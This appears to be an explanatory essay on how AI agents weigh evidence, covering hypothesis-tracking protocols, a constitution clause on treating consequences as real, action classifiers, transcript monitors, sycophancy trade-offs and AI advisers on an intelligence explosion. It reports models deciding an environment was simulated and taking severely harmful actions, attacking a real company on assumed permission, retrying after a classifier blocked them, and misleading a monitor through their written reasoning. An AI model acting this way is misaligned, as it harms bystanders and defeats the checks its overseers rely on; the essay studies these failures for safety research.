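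The protocol, which shows whether an agent is using its evidence, worked better with stronger models. GPT-5.5 produced about 15 hypotheses per run and resolved all of them. GPT-5.4-mini produced about seven and left 36% of them open. GPT-4.1 produced four, and in one run it ran calculations but never attached a result to any hypothesis. This fits the earlier finding that scaffolds affected success much less than the model's own abilities did.

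Its main weakness is that the agent decides what counts as good evidence and how far to change its estimates. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 70% ended up supported. Since support requires at least 80%, any that started between 70% and 80% must have risen, which breaks the martingale property. Either the agent's first estimates were too cautious, or it tested the hypotheses it favoured too leniently. The researchers propose automatic checks or a separate agent to audit the evidence. An auditor would have to check the calculations as well as the explanation, because AI reviewers sometimes believe distorted write-ups.

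### Acting as if the consequences may be real

All these methods may fail, and a model will sometimes hold a false belief when it matters. Developers can limit the damage by making the model's behavior depend less on that belief. For example, in its constitution for Claude, which describes the character and conduct it wants from its models, Anthropic asks Claude to behave as if the consequences may be real even when Claude suspects it is being tested.

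In effect, the clause sets a minimum for the probability a model assigns to a situation being real. Suppose a model treats harming a stranger as 50 times as bad as finishing its task is good. It should then stop if the chance that the stranger is real is above 2%, but it can avoid stopping by arguing its estimate down from 5% to 1%, much as Mythos 5 did. A minimum of 5% would keep the estimate above the 2% threshold, so the model should stop however cleverly it argues.

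Under the clause, a model should ask whether its next step would be acceptable both if the environment is real and if it is simulated. Several times, Mythos 5 met a sign that it was on the real internet and instead remarked that its next step would work in either case. What it did already didn't depend on whether it believed the environment was real, but in a harmful way. A security exercise can still go ahead under this rule, because attacking a machine that its owner has offered for the purpose is acceptable even if the machine is real.

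Some evidence suggests that newer models behave more like this. In Anthropic's simulated exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 concluded less often than Mythos 5 that the situation was fake. When they reached that conclusion, they were also less likely to take a severely harmful action, though both models still sometimes did. Anthropic did not test whether the constitution caused the change.

The clause protects only against mistakes about what is real. Opus 4.7 accepted that it had found a real company but attacked it anyway because it assumed it had permission. A rule that also covered this case would have to require the model to doubt its permissions, and a model that doubted everything would be of little use.

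Developers can also put the check outside the model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has an automatic mode in which a separate classifier examines each proposed action and can block it. Anthropic ran this classifier on the records of the incidents and found that it would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked so much like a normal exercise. When the classifier blocked an action, Mythos 5 often tried a similar one, which the classifier also blocked.

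### Yielding too easily and yielding too little

A model that readily revises its answers when challenged is easy to correct but also easy to mislead. If developers train it to resist challenges, it will reject correct ones along with false ones. Suppose users challenge a model's answers 1,000 times, and 300 of the challenges are correct. A model that always gives way ends up right 300 times. One that never gives way ends up right 700 times but leaves 300 errors uncorrected. A model that accepts 80% of the correct challenges and 10% of the incorrect ones ends up right 870 times.

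Much of the conflict therefore comes from making a model equally resistant to every challenge. An instruction to resist pressure, like the one that made Gemma move in the opposite direction to users' demands, changes how much a model yields but doesn't help it tell good reasons from bad ones. Training against sycophancy risks the same problem if it rewards a model simply for keeping its answer.

Anthropic's tests of another monitor show how hard it can be to avoid both errors. The monitor, a language model, reads the records of an agent's work afterwards and looks for dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was a simulation. When Anthropic removed that reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. But reading a model's reasoning can also help a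 monitor detect harm. The monitor caught the internal research model because that model had noticed the harm and written about it, and would probably have missed the incident otherwise.

Bayes' rule gives partial guidance. It implies that evidence anyone can fake should move an agent very little. Suppose a notice reading "this is a test system" appears on 90% of test systems and 1% of live ones. The notice is then 90 times more likely on a test system, and an agent should take it seriously. Once attackers learn that agents trust the notice, they may put it on 45% of the live systems that agents encounter, which lowers the ratio to 2. An ideal agent would anticipate this and rely on signs that are hard to imitate. To do the same, a real agent has to know a good deal about the people who might deceive it, and its training data may predate the trick.

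Designers can also set different standards of evidence for different actions. An agent that stops work because of a false alarm usually wastes some of its owner's time, but one that attacks a stranger because of a false assurance may do much more harm. So the agent should need only weak evidence to pause and strong evidence to do something it can't undo. This makes it correctable where correction matters most, without requiring it to believe whatever it hears. The off-switch game supports this arrangement as long as the robot is unsure what people want.

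Making an agent quick to pause doesn't work everywhere. Someone who can halt it with a weak excuse can sabotage it, which would be dangerous if the agent were running a hospital's alarms. A model that pauses too often will also annoy its users, who may then prefer a more reckless one. Anthropic's employees preferred the more reckless version when they compared the two versions of Mythos 5.

### Advisers that could warn against AI development

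If AI systems took over the work of improving AI, progress might speed up until nobody could control it, a possibility known as an intelligence explosion. Some writers hope that AI systems with good judgement would help people decide whether to let this happen. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, argues that AI advisers could prevent an intelligence explosion if it is dangerous. People would have to turn to the advisers for advice, and the advisers' reasoning would have to deserve that trust. Different advisers would also need enough shared ground to trust one another's reasoning. They would then all advise against an intelligence explosion, and people could coordinate around that advice.

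In *Increasing AI strategic competence as a safety approach*, Wei Dai (2026) proposes making AI systems better at strategy. Such a system might recognise that neither it nor anyone else could yet make a much more powerful system safe, and help people arrange a pause. Dai had previously hoped to make AI systems better at philosophy, but thinks strategy may be easier to improve because it is clearer what a good answer looks like. He warns that the plan could backfire if the systems have bad goals, since being better at strategy would also help them take power.

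An essay from Forethought gives a reason to think that good advice could matter a great deal. Hardly anyone in power wants AI to take over, so a takeover would mostly be an "unforced error" by people who underestimated the risk. Its author would more than halve his estimate of the chance of a takeover if he expected people to have reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about it.

Critics of Dai's proposal reply that many people already think building superintelligence now is a bad idea but lack the power to coordinate everyone else. Advisers might still change this by giving rivals the same advice at the same time. But *Good AI epistemics as an offramp from the intelligence explosion* acknowledges that models could differ in how much risk they accept. Some groups might listen to cautious models while others raced ahead.

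Another concern in the essay is that developers have an incentive to train away whatever concerns a model expresses about AI development. If they succeeded, the model would say that the next system was safe whether or not it was. Its reassurance would have a likelihood ratio close to one, so it would be almost no evidence of safety. A warning from the same model would be much stronger evidence, because it would have survived training designed to remove it. People who rely on AI advisers therefore need to know what the developer rewarded in training to judge how much weight to give the advisers' conclusions.

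AI systems improve fastest where they get plenty of feedback, as in mathematics and programming, but strategy for an unprecedented event offers almost none. In a discussion of the essay, Dai asked whether anyone could give AI good judgement where feedback is scarce without making it more capable in general, which might bring the danger closer. The essay's author replied that people could collect examples of good reasoning on unclear questions, or build institutions and software around existing models to get better judgement out of them. He admitted he had no examples of the first approach ready.
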